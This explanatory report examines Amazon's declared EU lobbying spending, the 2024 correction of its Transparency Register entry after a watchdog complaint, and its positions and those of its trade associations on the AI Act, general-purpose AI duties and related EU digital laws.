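# Amazon's EU lobbying spending and its positions on the AI Act

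## What is the EU Transparency Register, and what was being decided in the AI Act?

Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, declares how much it spends each year on lobbying European Union institutions in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. In 2024 the company raised its declared figure for one year from €2.75 million to €5 million after three watchdog groups complained that the first figure was too low (Kroet, 2024, *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*, Euronews). Between 2021 and 2024 the EU negotiated the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which affects Amazon as both a maker and a user of AI.

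The three groups behind the complaint both investigate and campaign. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), in Brussels, researches corporate lobbying of the EU and wants to reduce its influence on policy. LobbyControl, a German association, campaigns for stricter disclosure of lobbying and for limits on the political power of large companies. SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations in Amsterdam, investigates multinationals and presses governments to restrain them. None is neutral about Amazon. When Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) announced the complaint, its researcher Bram Vranken referred to "Amazon's problematic business model", and according to a press release on EuropaWire, all three groups joined trade unions in asking the Parliament's president to withdraw the company's lobbying badges. Whether they were right about Amazon's entry is a separate question that depends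 on the register's rules.

### How the register works

The register's present rules date from July 2021 and are set out in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The agreement is between the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, which amend and pass them. Its full title includes the phrase "mandatory transparency register", but lobbyists have no general legal duty to register. Instead, the institutions limit access for those who don't. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, written by the register's secretariat, Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, and Parliament requires registration before it grants a long-term access pass or lets an organisation speak at a committee hearing. A company of Amazon's size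 that wants to be heard in Brussels therefore has little choice but to register.

Lobbying here means any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. It includes meetings, replies to consultations, publicity campaigns, position papers, draft amendments and research that a company pays for. It excludes legal advice on how to comply with existing law, submissions in a competition case, answers to an institution's specific request for facts, and chance encounters. The exclusion of competition cases matters for Amazon because the Commission had two antitrust investigations open against it until December 2022.

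A company's figure includes the pay of staff who lobby, in proportion to the time they spend on it, and a matching share of rent and office costs. It also includes spending on campaigns, events and travel, the fees of intermediaries (consultancies and law firms that lobby for a client), and part of what the company pays to trade associations and similar bodies. For example, the secretariat says that if an association spends 60% of its time on lobbying, each member should count 60% of its membership fee. The company estimates the percentages itself and has to judge which memberships and sponsorships to include.

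The company then declares its spending as a band rather than an exact amount. Bands are €250,000 wide between €1 million and €3 million, €500,000 wide from there to €7 million, and €1 million wide up to €10 million. A single open-ended band covers everything from €10 million up. Amazon's two figures are the lower limits of their bands, which were €2,750,000 to €2,999,999 before the correction and €5,000,000 to €5,499,999 after it. The correction therefore added between €2 million and €2.75 million.

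Three further features limit what anyone can read out of such a figure:

- It covers the most recent financial year for which the company has closed its accounts, so it always trails events.
- A corporate group registers once. Amazon's shops, warehouses and cloud business all come under one total.
- The total has no breakdown by law. A company lists the titles of the EU proposals it has tried to influence, but attaches no sum to any of them.

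The register can show that Amazon lobbied on the AI Act, but not how much it spent doing so, because a company's own spending can't be matched to individual laws. The closest thing to a breakdown is in the entries of intermediaries such as consultancies, which list a revenue band for each client alongside the laws concerned. If a consultancy worked on only one law for a client, a reader can match the revenue band to that law. Totals for the whole technology sector can also count the same money twice, because the secretariat lets a company declare the fee it pays to a trade association and lets the association declare that fee as part of its budget.

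The secretariat, a joint office of the three institutions' transparency units, checks entries. It screens new applications and may ask for supporting material, but registrants supply their own data and are responsible for its accuracy. Anyone may complain that an entry breaks the code of conduct, which requires information to be complete, up to date, accurate and not misleading. The complaint must include evidence and be submitted within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant then has 20 working days to respond.

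Under the 2021 agreement, a registrant that corrects an inaccurate entry within those 20 days stays on the register, and the secretariat closes the case. A registrant that misses the deadline can still correct the entry after the secretariat has reported its findings. The secretariat removes the registrant only if it still fails to make the correction, or if the secretariat thinks a formal warning is too mild. The secretariat may then bar the organisation from registering again for up to two years and publish the measure, but it cannot impose a fine. A reader can therefore infer from a corrected entry that the earlier figure was wrong, but not that the company meant to mislead.

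Wrong entries are common, and many of them are too high. The Brussels Times, in *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*, reported that one round of checks by campaigners led to €2.45 million in additions and €23.1 million in reductions, while entries worth another €22.2 million were removed from the register. One of the removed entries was from Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support body that had declared up to €2 million although it held no Parliament passes and had no recorded lobbying meetings. A large declared figure is weak evidence of heavy lobbying unless something else supports it. The EU institutions have since been discussing changes, and the register's website lists papers from November 2025 by a working group on revising the system.

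### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and placed few requirements on most other AI. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of the release of ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the procedure. Negotiators from the three institutions then met in trilogues, the closed talks that settle the final text of an EU law, and reached a deal in December 2023.

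The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, began in August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties followed in August 2026.

By then the EU had amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026. The Omnibus delays many of the high-risk duties and gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices has until August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the GPAI rules kept their original timetable. Since 2 December 2026, providers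 of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 have also had to meet the Act's transparency rules for synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

Sorting AI by use works for a program that screens job applicants. It works badly for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models like the one behind ChatGPT, which one company trains and thousands of others build into products that the first company may never see. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on such a model and the tool discriminates. The firm chose the use, but usually only the model's developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model. Much of the lobbying on GPAI concerned which of the two should carry the legal duties.

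Industry mostly wanted the Act's duties to depend on how AI is used. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) contradicted the Act's risk-based logic and could cut Europe off from useful systems. It also pointed out that the Commission's draft had left GPAI out. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should address "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) obtained. CEO's *Byte by byte* replied that such a rule would leave the development of these models largely unregulated and put the burden on the companies that apply them. It also cited a Stanford University study which found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing power. That finding is the hardest for industry to answer, because a downstream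 firm cannot vouch for data that nobody has described to it. However, CEO's documents come mainly from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and are not evidence of what Amazon wanted.

The Council proposed a compromise that postponed the hard part, which was deciding how high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Under Article 4b of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use would have to meet those requirements after the Commission had adapted them in secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Article 4c fully exempted a provider from Article 4b if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, so long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. This exemption might have been broad for a developer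 with good lawyers, depending on how regulators read "good faith".

Parliament placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models that others can adapt. Article 28b of its text applied regardless of the model's eventual use (European Parliament, 2024). Before release, a provider would have to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have to check its data sources for bias, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, work to limit energy use, give downstream companies adequate documentation and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The duties covered models released as open source or offered as a service.

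A week before the last trilogue, the Council's presidency circulated a merged text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It kept Parliament's idea of regulating the model itself, but shortened the list of duties for all providers and set heavier duties for models that posed "systemic risk". The final Act has the same two tiers. Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content (some open-source models are exempt from the first two). A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

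The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which places it in the upper tier, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The presidency's November draft had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and had required all GPAI providers to evaluate their models, which the final Act requires only in the upper tier. The last weeks of negotiation therefore eased the rules for ordinary models and brought more large models under the stricter rules. In May 2026, more than 30 models exceeded the threshold, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited by Tech Jack Solutions.

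### Where Amazon stands in all this

Amazon trains its own models, including the Nova family, and has the provider duties just described for them. Through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), it also sells access to other companies' models. The original developer has the main duties for those models, but AWS's customers need the developer's documentation to comply, and a rule that discouraged developers from offering models in Europe would reduce AWS's sales. Article 28a of Parliament's draft would also have affected this business by voiding unfair contract terms that a company imposed on a small firm or start-up when supplying tools or services for a high-risk system.

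Amazon also has a financial interest in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2023, midway through the trilogues, it announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. Anthropic builds models of the size the systemic-risk tier is meant to cover, so the threshold and the duties for models above it can affect the value of Amazon's stake. CEO counts the partnership among the deals by which large technology companies entrench their position in AI.

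Amazon is a deployer in its shops and warehouses, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. The high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks to workers or monitor and evaluate their performance. Amazon may have the opposite interest in this role, since a deployer that relies on someone else's model gains when the developer carries more of the burden. Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to an agreement, before introducing a high-risk system, but the final Act requires them only to inform workers and their representatives. Kroet reported that in February 2024 Parliament barred 14 Amazon lobbyists from its premises because the company had missed hearings and site visits, which members had wanted after media reports of possible monitoring of its workers. After the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk rules for such workplace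 systems do not apply until December 2027.

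## How much did Amazon declare, and why was the figure corrected?

Amazon declared that it spent at least €3 million on EU lobbying in 2021. Its latest declaration, in the register by May 2026, is for at least €9 million. Some of the increase is a correction rather than new spending, but it is unclear how much, because the figures from before and after the complaint probably cover different financial years.

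### Amazon's declarations by year

The official register doesn't keep past entries in a form that allows comparison, so the figures for earlier years come from LobbyFacts, an archive that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have built from daily copies of the register. Both groups are parties to the dispute, but Amazon declared the figures itself.

SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*, a joint profile by the three watchdogs, covers 2021 and 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's spring 2024 newsletter, *We won*, and Kroet cover the correction. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the latest figures and compares the register on 11 May 2026 with the same date in 2025 and 2020.

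| Financial year | Band first declared | Revision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | |
| 2021 | €3,000,000–3,499,999 | | SOMO |
| 2022 | €2,750,000–2,999,999 | | SOMO; Corporate Europe Observatory |
| 2023 (probable year) | €4,500,000–4,999,999, by March 2024 | €5,000,000–5,499,999, by October 2024 | Corporate Europe Observatory; Kroet |
| 2024 (probable year) | €7,000,000–7,999,999 | | LobbyControl |
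| 2025 (probable year) | €9,000,000–9,999,999 | | LobbyControl |

These sources mostly give the lower limit of each band, and the upper limit comes from the register's rules. The row for 2020 is blank because LobbyControl's comparison implies a figure of €1.75 million in May 2020, when that year's accounts were still open, so the figure must describe an earlier year.

LobbyControl doesn't give the financial year for Amazon's €9 million, or for the €7 million implied by its statement that the figure rose by €2 million in a year. But The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* dates the report's overall total to 2025. In 2024 Amazon had also updated its entry by March, so a figure in the register in May most likely covers the previous year.

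Sources give two figures for Amazon's spending before the correction, €2.75 million and €3 million. SOMO puts the spending at €3 million in 2021 and slightly less in 2022. But the band for 2022 ends one euro short of €3 million, so a writer who quotes its upper limit would also give "€3 million" for 2022. The newest figure, close to €10 million, probably also reflects the top of a band, in this case the one that starts at €9 million. It comes from a Financial Times analysis that Kitson (2026) reported in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*.

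A meeting record from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), confirms that the entry belongs to Amazon Europe Core SARL. The entry most likely covers AWS, because corporate groups are expected to register once, but this isn't certain. SOMO found separate EU lobbying spending by Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming subsidiary. Twitch and two associate companies, Twilio and Deliveroo, spent a combined €425,000 lobbying on several EU laws, including the AI Act. SOMO listed no separate EU spending by AWS, although it did list separate AWS spending in France and Germany.

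### The complaint and the correction

The watchdogs published their profile on 24 November 2023. In the accompanying press release, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) announced a complaint to the register's secretariat and said that Amazon's declared budget "appears to be an under-estimate". The groups also accused Amazon of incomplete disclosure, because SOMO had found two think tanks that the company funded but did not list, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and the Centre for European Reform (CER).

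The groups filed the complaint in December, and the secretariat notified Amazon the same month. According to Kroet, who cited a letter from the secretariat, several exchanges followed about the role of Amazon's intermediaries and think tanks. The inquiry was still open in late February 2024, when Parliament decided to withdraw the company's access badges.

Amazon then raised its declared figure twice, from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million by 14 March 2024, when trade unions and campaign groups published a letter asking for a wider ban, and to €5 million by October. The secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its relationship with CEPS and CER. After the adjustment, two consultancies, Telage and Leading Edge, listed Amazon as a client.

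Amazon did not publicly concede that the earlier figure was wrong. Its spokesperson told Euronews that the company works with trade associations and think tanks and communicates with EU officials, and added, "We update our entry in the EU Transparency Register in line with the guidelines". Amazon had given SOMO almost the same statement in November 2023, when the entry still showed the lower figure and omitted the two think tanks. It repeated the statement to The Brussels Times in March 2024 (*Amazon faces call for 'comprehensive' lobbying ban in European Parliament*). The statement therefore doesn't explain why the figure changed.

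In the same article, Bram Vranken, a researcher at CEO, said Amazon had "clearly been under-reporting its lobbying budget for years". The correction gives some support to the charge of under-reporting, but "for years" is an inference, because the known revisions don't cover 2021 or earlier.

The change from €2.75 million to €5 million is an increase of 82%, but Euronews reported that Amazon spends "45% more" than it had declared. The 45% is the difference of €2.25 million as a share of the new total. It would be the share missing from the earlier declaration if both amounts described the same year. Both amounts are the lower limits of bands, so the actual rise could be anywhere between 67% and 100%.

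The two figures probably do not describe the same year. Euronews presented both as figures for 2023, but the €2.75 million was already in the register in November 2023, before the year had ended, and SOMO dated it to 2022. The spring 2024 entry probably covers 2023, the year for which CEO quoted Amazon's consultancy fees from the register. If so, Amazon moved to a new financial year while the complaint was open, and the 82% increase combines a correction with real growth. Only the change from €4.5 million to €5 million looks like a revision within a single year. Real growth in 2023 is quite possible, since Amazon's declared figure rose by a further €2 million in each of the next two years.

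### Was €2.75 million plausible?

SOMO reported that 13 consultancies accounted for 77% of Amazon's lobbying budget in 2022. If that budget was €2.75–3 million, the consultancies' fees would have been €2.12–2.31 million. That would leave €0.63–0.69 million for Amazon's own lobbyists, their offices and travel, and the lobbying share of its payments to more than 60 business associations and 15 think tanks and forums.

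Amazon had 14 lobbyists with Parliament badges in February 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. If it had a similar number in 2022 and spent the whole remainder on them, each would have cost €45,000–49,000, with nothing left for rent or memberships. LobbyControl considers comparable entries suspicious, such as the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo's declaration of €300,000–399,999 for seven full-time lobbyists, or €43,000–57,000 each.

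However, badges are a poor measure of working time. LobbyControl also describes a defence industry association that has 14 badges but declares the equivalent of only 2.25 full-time lobbyists. If Amazon's badge-holders also lobbied part-time, the original figure of €0.63 million, though suspiciously low, could have covered their pay and some membership fees.

The entry for 2023 is better evidence. CEO found that Amazon paid 20 consultancies between €2.09 million and €3.10 million that year, so its consultancy fees may hardly have changed from 2022. Subtracting these fees from the corrected total of €5–5.5 million leaves €1.9–3.4 million for everything else, about three to five times the remainder for 2022. It seems more likely that Amazon had previously undercounted the cost of its Brussels office and memberships than that it expanded them so quickly. Undercounting would also fit the secretariat's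 questions about think tanks.

Memberships matter to the total because Amazon has lobbied through associations. SOMO cites internal memos, leaked to Politico in 2020, about a proposed EU law on the privacy of electronic communications. The memos describe a strategy of passing Amazon's positions through several groups, including the technology associations CCIA and DigitalEurope and the marketing association FEDMA. Amazon also sponsors ACT – the App Association, SME Connect and Allied for Startups. Policymakers or former employees have criticised all three for taking money from large technology companies and echoing their positions.

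The consultancies that worked for Amazon registered 69 lobbying topics, some of which overlapped. Four firms, for example, worked on the same product safety law. The number of firms and their combined fees don't show how much Amazon spent on the AI Act.

Amazon also pays for work that the register may not count. It is a client of Charles River Associates and Compass Lexecon, consultancies that advise companies on the economics of competition cases, and the register excludes submissions in such cases. But SOMO reports that Amazon funded an academic paper, co-written by a Charles River consultant, that argued against EU and Italian investigations of its marketplace. Such research can count as lobbying if it is meant to influence policy. Amazon also donates to the Toulouse School of Economics and to a competition programme at the European University Institute in Florence.

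According to LobbyControl's research, which SOMO cites, Amazon ran print advertisements worth €8.1 million (at gross prices) in 2021 to improve its image. In 2022 it ran a television campaign in Germany and Austria worth €19 million. That campaign alone was worth more than the €18.8 million that Amazon had declared for EU lobbying since 2013, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count in February 2024. The register counts publicity only if it aims to influence EU policy, so most image advertising probably doesn't count.

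### Comparison with other technology companies

When Amazon corrected its entry in 2024, it was still the smallest spender of the five largest American technology companies. By 2026 only Meta declared more.

| Company | May 2020 | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | €9 million | €10 million or more |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €5 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €6.5 million | €8 million |
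| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million | €7 million |
| Google | | €6 million | €4.5 million |

The October 2024 figures come from Kroet. The 2020 and 2026 figures come from LobbyControl's totals and the increases it reports, except Google's 2026 figure, which comes from Kitson. All are the amounts listed in the register at the time, so they cover spending in earlier years.

Amazon's declared spending has grown fastest, by 414% since 2020. Its low starting point exaggerates the percentage, particularly if Amazon was already leaving costs out. But its increase of €7.25 million is also the largest in LobbyControl's comparison. Google's declared spending, by contrast, fell between October 2024 and October 2026.

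CEO and LobbyControl have also added up declared spending for the whole digital industry. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* gives their totals as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 56% in four years. The Brussels Times reports that the number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 between 2023 and 2025.

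These totals are imprecise. DigitalEurope is among the ten largest spenders and Amazon is one of its members, so part of Amazon's membership fee may appear in both declarations. Corrections to declared figures also show up as growth in spending. The totals probably include about €2.75 million for Amazon in 2023 and €7 million in 2025. If so, Amazon accounts for about a ninth of the sector's increase between those years, and some of Amazon's increase came from fuller reporting.

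In 2026, LobbyControl counted only companies and associations that declared at least €1 million. Its technology total of €73 million covers 23 of them and isn't comparable with the €151 million. Amazon accounts for 27% of this smaller group's increase since 2020.

### Spending in France and Germany

Amazon also lobbies national governments, partly to influence the positions they take in the Council. SOMO found that Amazon, AWS and Twitch spent more than €2.4 million in Germany in 2022, and Amazon and AWS spent at least €1.2 million in France. The French figure was twelve times the amount in Amazon's first disclosure in France, which covered 2017.

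Amazon's lobbying spending in France and Germany totalled €3.6 million in 2022, more than it declared at EU level that year. SOMO concluded that the company prioritised national lobbying, but this depends on the EU figure that SOMO was disputing. If Amazon's true EU spending was closer to the €5 million it later declared, it spent more at EU level than in the two countries combined.

The national figures don't belong in Amazon's EU total because each register has its own rules, but some of the work they cover overlaps with Amazon's EU lobbying. For example, Amazon's entry in the German register, published by the Bundestag (2026), lists a report the company commissioned on how the EU's single market could help small businesses grow.

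AWS has its own entry in the German lobby register. The Bundestag's *Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL* (2023) lists its declared lobbying costs for 2022 in a band starting at €970,001. That is about 40% of the group's German spending. SOMO describes Amazon as very active in Ireland, where companies don't have to disclose a lobbying budget.

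## What did Amazon ask for on the AI Act and general-purpose AI?

In documents published under its own name, Amazon mostly asks for simpler enforcement of the AI Act. It wants one supervisor in each country, uniform rules across the EU and less overlap with other digital laws. Amazon does not ask in these documents for any specific duty on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to be removed or rewritten.

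The earliest of them dates from June 2024, six months after negotiators settled the Act's main terms, so they are poor evidence of what Amazon wanted during the negotiations. It is hard to find any reply from Amazon to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law, or to its 2021 consultation on the proposal. For those years, trade associations' positions are the main clues to Amazon's views on the definition of AI, the high-risk list and foundation models, but they are much weaker evidence than its own replies would be.

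### One supervisor in each country

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to name the authorities that enforce it. Amazon lobbied on Germany's choice. On 28 June 2024 AWS entered a request in the German parliament's lobby register, titled *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* ("laws implementing the European AI Act"). It asked for national implementation to be as harmonised as possible and for a central contact point to enforce AI-specific requirements, including those in other laws (Lobbyregister, 2024). Amazon Deutschland, which represents the group's shop, devices and media services, filed an almost identical request a day later, adding that the aim was to reduce bureaucracy for companies (Lobbyregister, 2024).

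Article 70 of the AI Act lets a country name several market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market comply with the Act. Article 74 normally leaves AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products, and AI in banking to financial supervisors. A country can depart from the Article 74 arrangement if its authorities coordinate, so Amazon was asking Germany to use an option the Act allows.

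A single supervisor would make little difference to Amazon's duties as a provider of GPAI models, because the Commission's AI Office enforces those. It would matter more for AI systems, including any that Amazon uses to manage warehouse workers. Without one, a company that sells a recruitment tool might have to deal with a product regulator, a data protection authority and a labour inspectorate in each country, and get conflicting answers. The drawback is a loss of expertise, since a labour inspectorate probably understands warehouse work better than a general AI regulator would.

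Amazon makes similar requests about many other EU laws. Its June 2026 register entry, *Amazon Deutschland Services GmbH* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists 30 legislative projects. In 11 of them, Amazon asks for harmonised, uniform or one-to-one implementation of EU rules, on subjects including batteries, packaging and freight documents. The AI Act request therefore looks like Amazon's usual position on EU law. Amazon attached no position paper to the request.

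Two other items in the entry may matter as much for AI in the workplace. Amazon wants a "balanced" and practical German law on employee data, and sent parliamentary groups papers about it in November 2024 and July 2025. It also asks for legal certainty in the German law that will implement the EU's Platform Work Directive, which regulates the use of algorithms to manage people who work through online platforms.

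### Overlap with the rules for platforms

In July 2025 Amazon answered a Commission survey on how the Digital Services Act (DSA) works with the EU's other digital laws. The DSA requires very large online platforms, including Amazon's shop, to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. Amazon (2025) complained that these duties could overlap with the AI Act when a platform builds in generative AI. If Amazon added a chatbot to its shop, for example, it might have to assess the chatbot's risks under both laws. Amazon said this duplication would "increase compliance burden without commensurate gains in regulatory effectiveness" and could stifle innovation.

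Amazon didn't name an article of the AI Act that it wanted to change. It asked the Commission to assess how the laws interact, check that their combined burden is proportionate and avoid duplicate reporting. It also wanted the rules to take more account of each platform's business model. It asked for an independent hearing officer in DSA cases, a safeguard companies already have in EU competition cases.

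Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is already presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties through the DSA's risk management, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The burden of complying with both laws may therefore be smaller than Amazon's paper implies. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and aren't binding, so Amazon had some reason to ask for more certainty.

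Amazon's examples of conflicting enforcement came from the DSA. It said, for instance, that EU and national proceedings over the rules on recommender systems, which choose what users see, were running at the same time. It gave no example of duplicate work that the AI Act had already caused, and the Act's duties for general-purpose AI only began the following month.

The paper may also conflict with Amazon's request in Germany. Amazon objected to letting authorities other than data protection regulators interpret the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But a single AI authority that enforced AI-specific requirements in other laws might have to interpret the GDPR. Amazon Deutschland nevertheless sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry in September 2025.

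### Public support and the Code of Practice

In public, Amazon supports the Act's aims, though this doesn't rule out objections to many of its duties. In *Building trust in AI* (2025), AWS said that it "supports the EU AI Act's goal of promoting trustworthy AI products and services" and that Amazon was among the first to sign the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges by companies to prepare for the Act before its duties apply.

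AWS also wants AI regulation to be risk-based and aligned between countries, according to ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*. The term "risk-based" doesn't reveal much about AWS's position on GPAI, because both the Commission and industry opponents of broad duties on models have used it to describe their approach.

AWS has also published research on the difficulties the Act causes for business, which Digital Watch covered in *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds*. The 68% figure doesn't show which duties cause the difficulties, and companies that struggle with a new law might need better guidance more than fewer duties.

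Amazon's clearest public decision on GPAI was to sign the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named Amazon among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows no exceptions for Amazon. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

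Large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory report covered by Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Amazon evidently found the terms acceptable, since it signed and Meta's refusal shows that a large provider could stay out. But even a company that found the Code too strict might sign, because providers that don't must show compliance in another way, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

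Three weeks earlier, Boniface de Champris, policy manager at the technology association CCIA Europe, had said that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (*AI Act*, 2025). In its leaked 2020 memos, Amazon named CCIA as one of the channels for its positions. Amazon may have disagreed with CCIA Europe's criticism, or shared it and signed the Code anyway.

### What the associations asked for

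An association's position is only indirect evidence of what a member wants. Members pay for the association and may help write its papers, but they also compromise and sometimes disagree. DigitalEurope, to which Amazon belongs, answered the Commission's White Paper in June 2020 with a call for a "balanced yet effective" framework. It also described its members in that reply as "an incredible variety of organisations" (DigitalEurope, 2020), so a position that suits them all may leave out what matters most to Amazon.

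DOT Europe, an association of online companies, made more specific requests in September 2021. It supported the Commission's risk-based approach but wanted narrower definitions and clearer duties (DOT Europe, 2021). The table compares its requests with the provisions they most likely concerned and with the final Act.

| Request | Provision in the 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude purely statistical and linear programming systems from the definition of AI | Article 3 and Annex I, which listed statistical and optimisation methods as AI techniques | No list of techniques; the definition depends on a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs |
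| Limit the high-risk category to dangerous and harmful uses | Article 6 and Annex III | Exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people |
| Change impractical requirements for training data | Article 10, which required data to be "free of errors and complete" | Requires this only "to the best extent possible" |
| Clarify responsibilities along the supply chain | Article 28, among others | Article 25 sets out when a company that adapts a system becomes its provider |

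These requests fit Amazon's business. Retailers and delivery companies plan routes and allocate stock using linear programming, a standard mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. Under the 2021 draft, some of that software might have counted as AI. The exemption from the high-risk category is less useful for systems that assess individual workers, because these usually involve profiling. But it isn't certain that Amazon belonged to DOT Europe in 2021, and a request that suits Amazon may have come from other companies.

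The same caution applies to the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU). In a position paper that followed its first response of July 2021, AmCham EU asked lawmakers to keep self-assessment, in which a provider checks its own high-risk system against the Act. The final Act allows this for most uses on the high-risk list. Amazon Deutschland lists membership of the American chamber in Germany, which is a different organisation.

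The associations' collective position on foundation models hardened late in the talks. A joint industry statement of 27 November 2023, shortly before the last trilogue, opposed the GPAI proposals under negotiation. A joint statement is even weaker evidence of one company's view than an association's own paper, because it contains only what all the signatories could accept. It does not establish whether Amazon opposed all duties on models or only particular ones.

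### Simplifying and delaying the Act

Amazon's own position on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems, is unclear. Amazon Deutschland updated its entry in the German Lobbyregister on 30 June 2026, shortly before the Omnibus took effect, but listed no item on the Omnibus. The entry has a general item on cutting bureaucracy, without proposals. Its AI Act request has the same wording as in September 2025, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

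Two associations that Amazon Deutschland belonged to at the time were more explicit. The German digital association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the Commission's wider package of changes to digital laws and asked for "harmonised regulation, legal clarity and a meaningful reduction of unnecessary rules". In April 2026 BVDW, the German digital economy association, and eco, an internet industry association, wrote to the German chancellor and digital minister about the negotiations. Their letter, *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026), urged both politicians to act to strengthen the use of AI in Germany. Amazon Deutschland lists BVDW among its memberships, but not eco.

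Like Bitkom, Amazon asks for harmonisation and legal clarity. But Bitkom's main argument was that without reform Europe could become more dependent on technology developed elsewhere. Amazon can't simply share that argument, because it is an American company that sells such technology to Europeans.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also have put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large platforms, which is close to what Amazon had asked for. The Commission already supervises these platforms under the DSA, so Amazon's shop would have had the same main enforcer for both laws. This similarity doesn't show that Amazon influenced the proposal, because the Commission may have had other reasons for it.

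AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the package's changes could lower consumer and data protection. It also objected that the Commission was using a fast procedure meant for purely technical amendments. The package covered other laws besides the AI Act, including the GDPR, so this criticism doesn't apply equally to every part of it.

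### Should duties follow control?

The best guide to Amazon's view on dividing duties between providers and deployers is what AWS tells its customers. AWS treats compliance as a shared responsibility, according to Digital Watch. It provides tools and guidance, and customers must ensure their own applications meet the law. The tools include AI Service Cards, which describe the intended uses and limits of AWS services, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

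The argument for this division is that duties should fall on whoever controls the risk. A hospital and a video game studio can use the same model through AWS, but a mistake could do far more harm in the hospital. The customer chooses the task, supplies the data and decides whether a person checks the results. If the developer or AWS had to answer for every use, it would have to ban risky uses or monitor its customers closely. Many customers would refuse such monitoring, particularly those that handle medical records or compete with Amazon. This could reduce the number of models sold in Europe and raise prices for the small companies that build on them.

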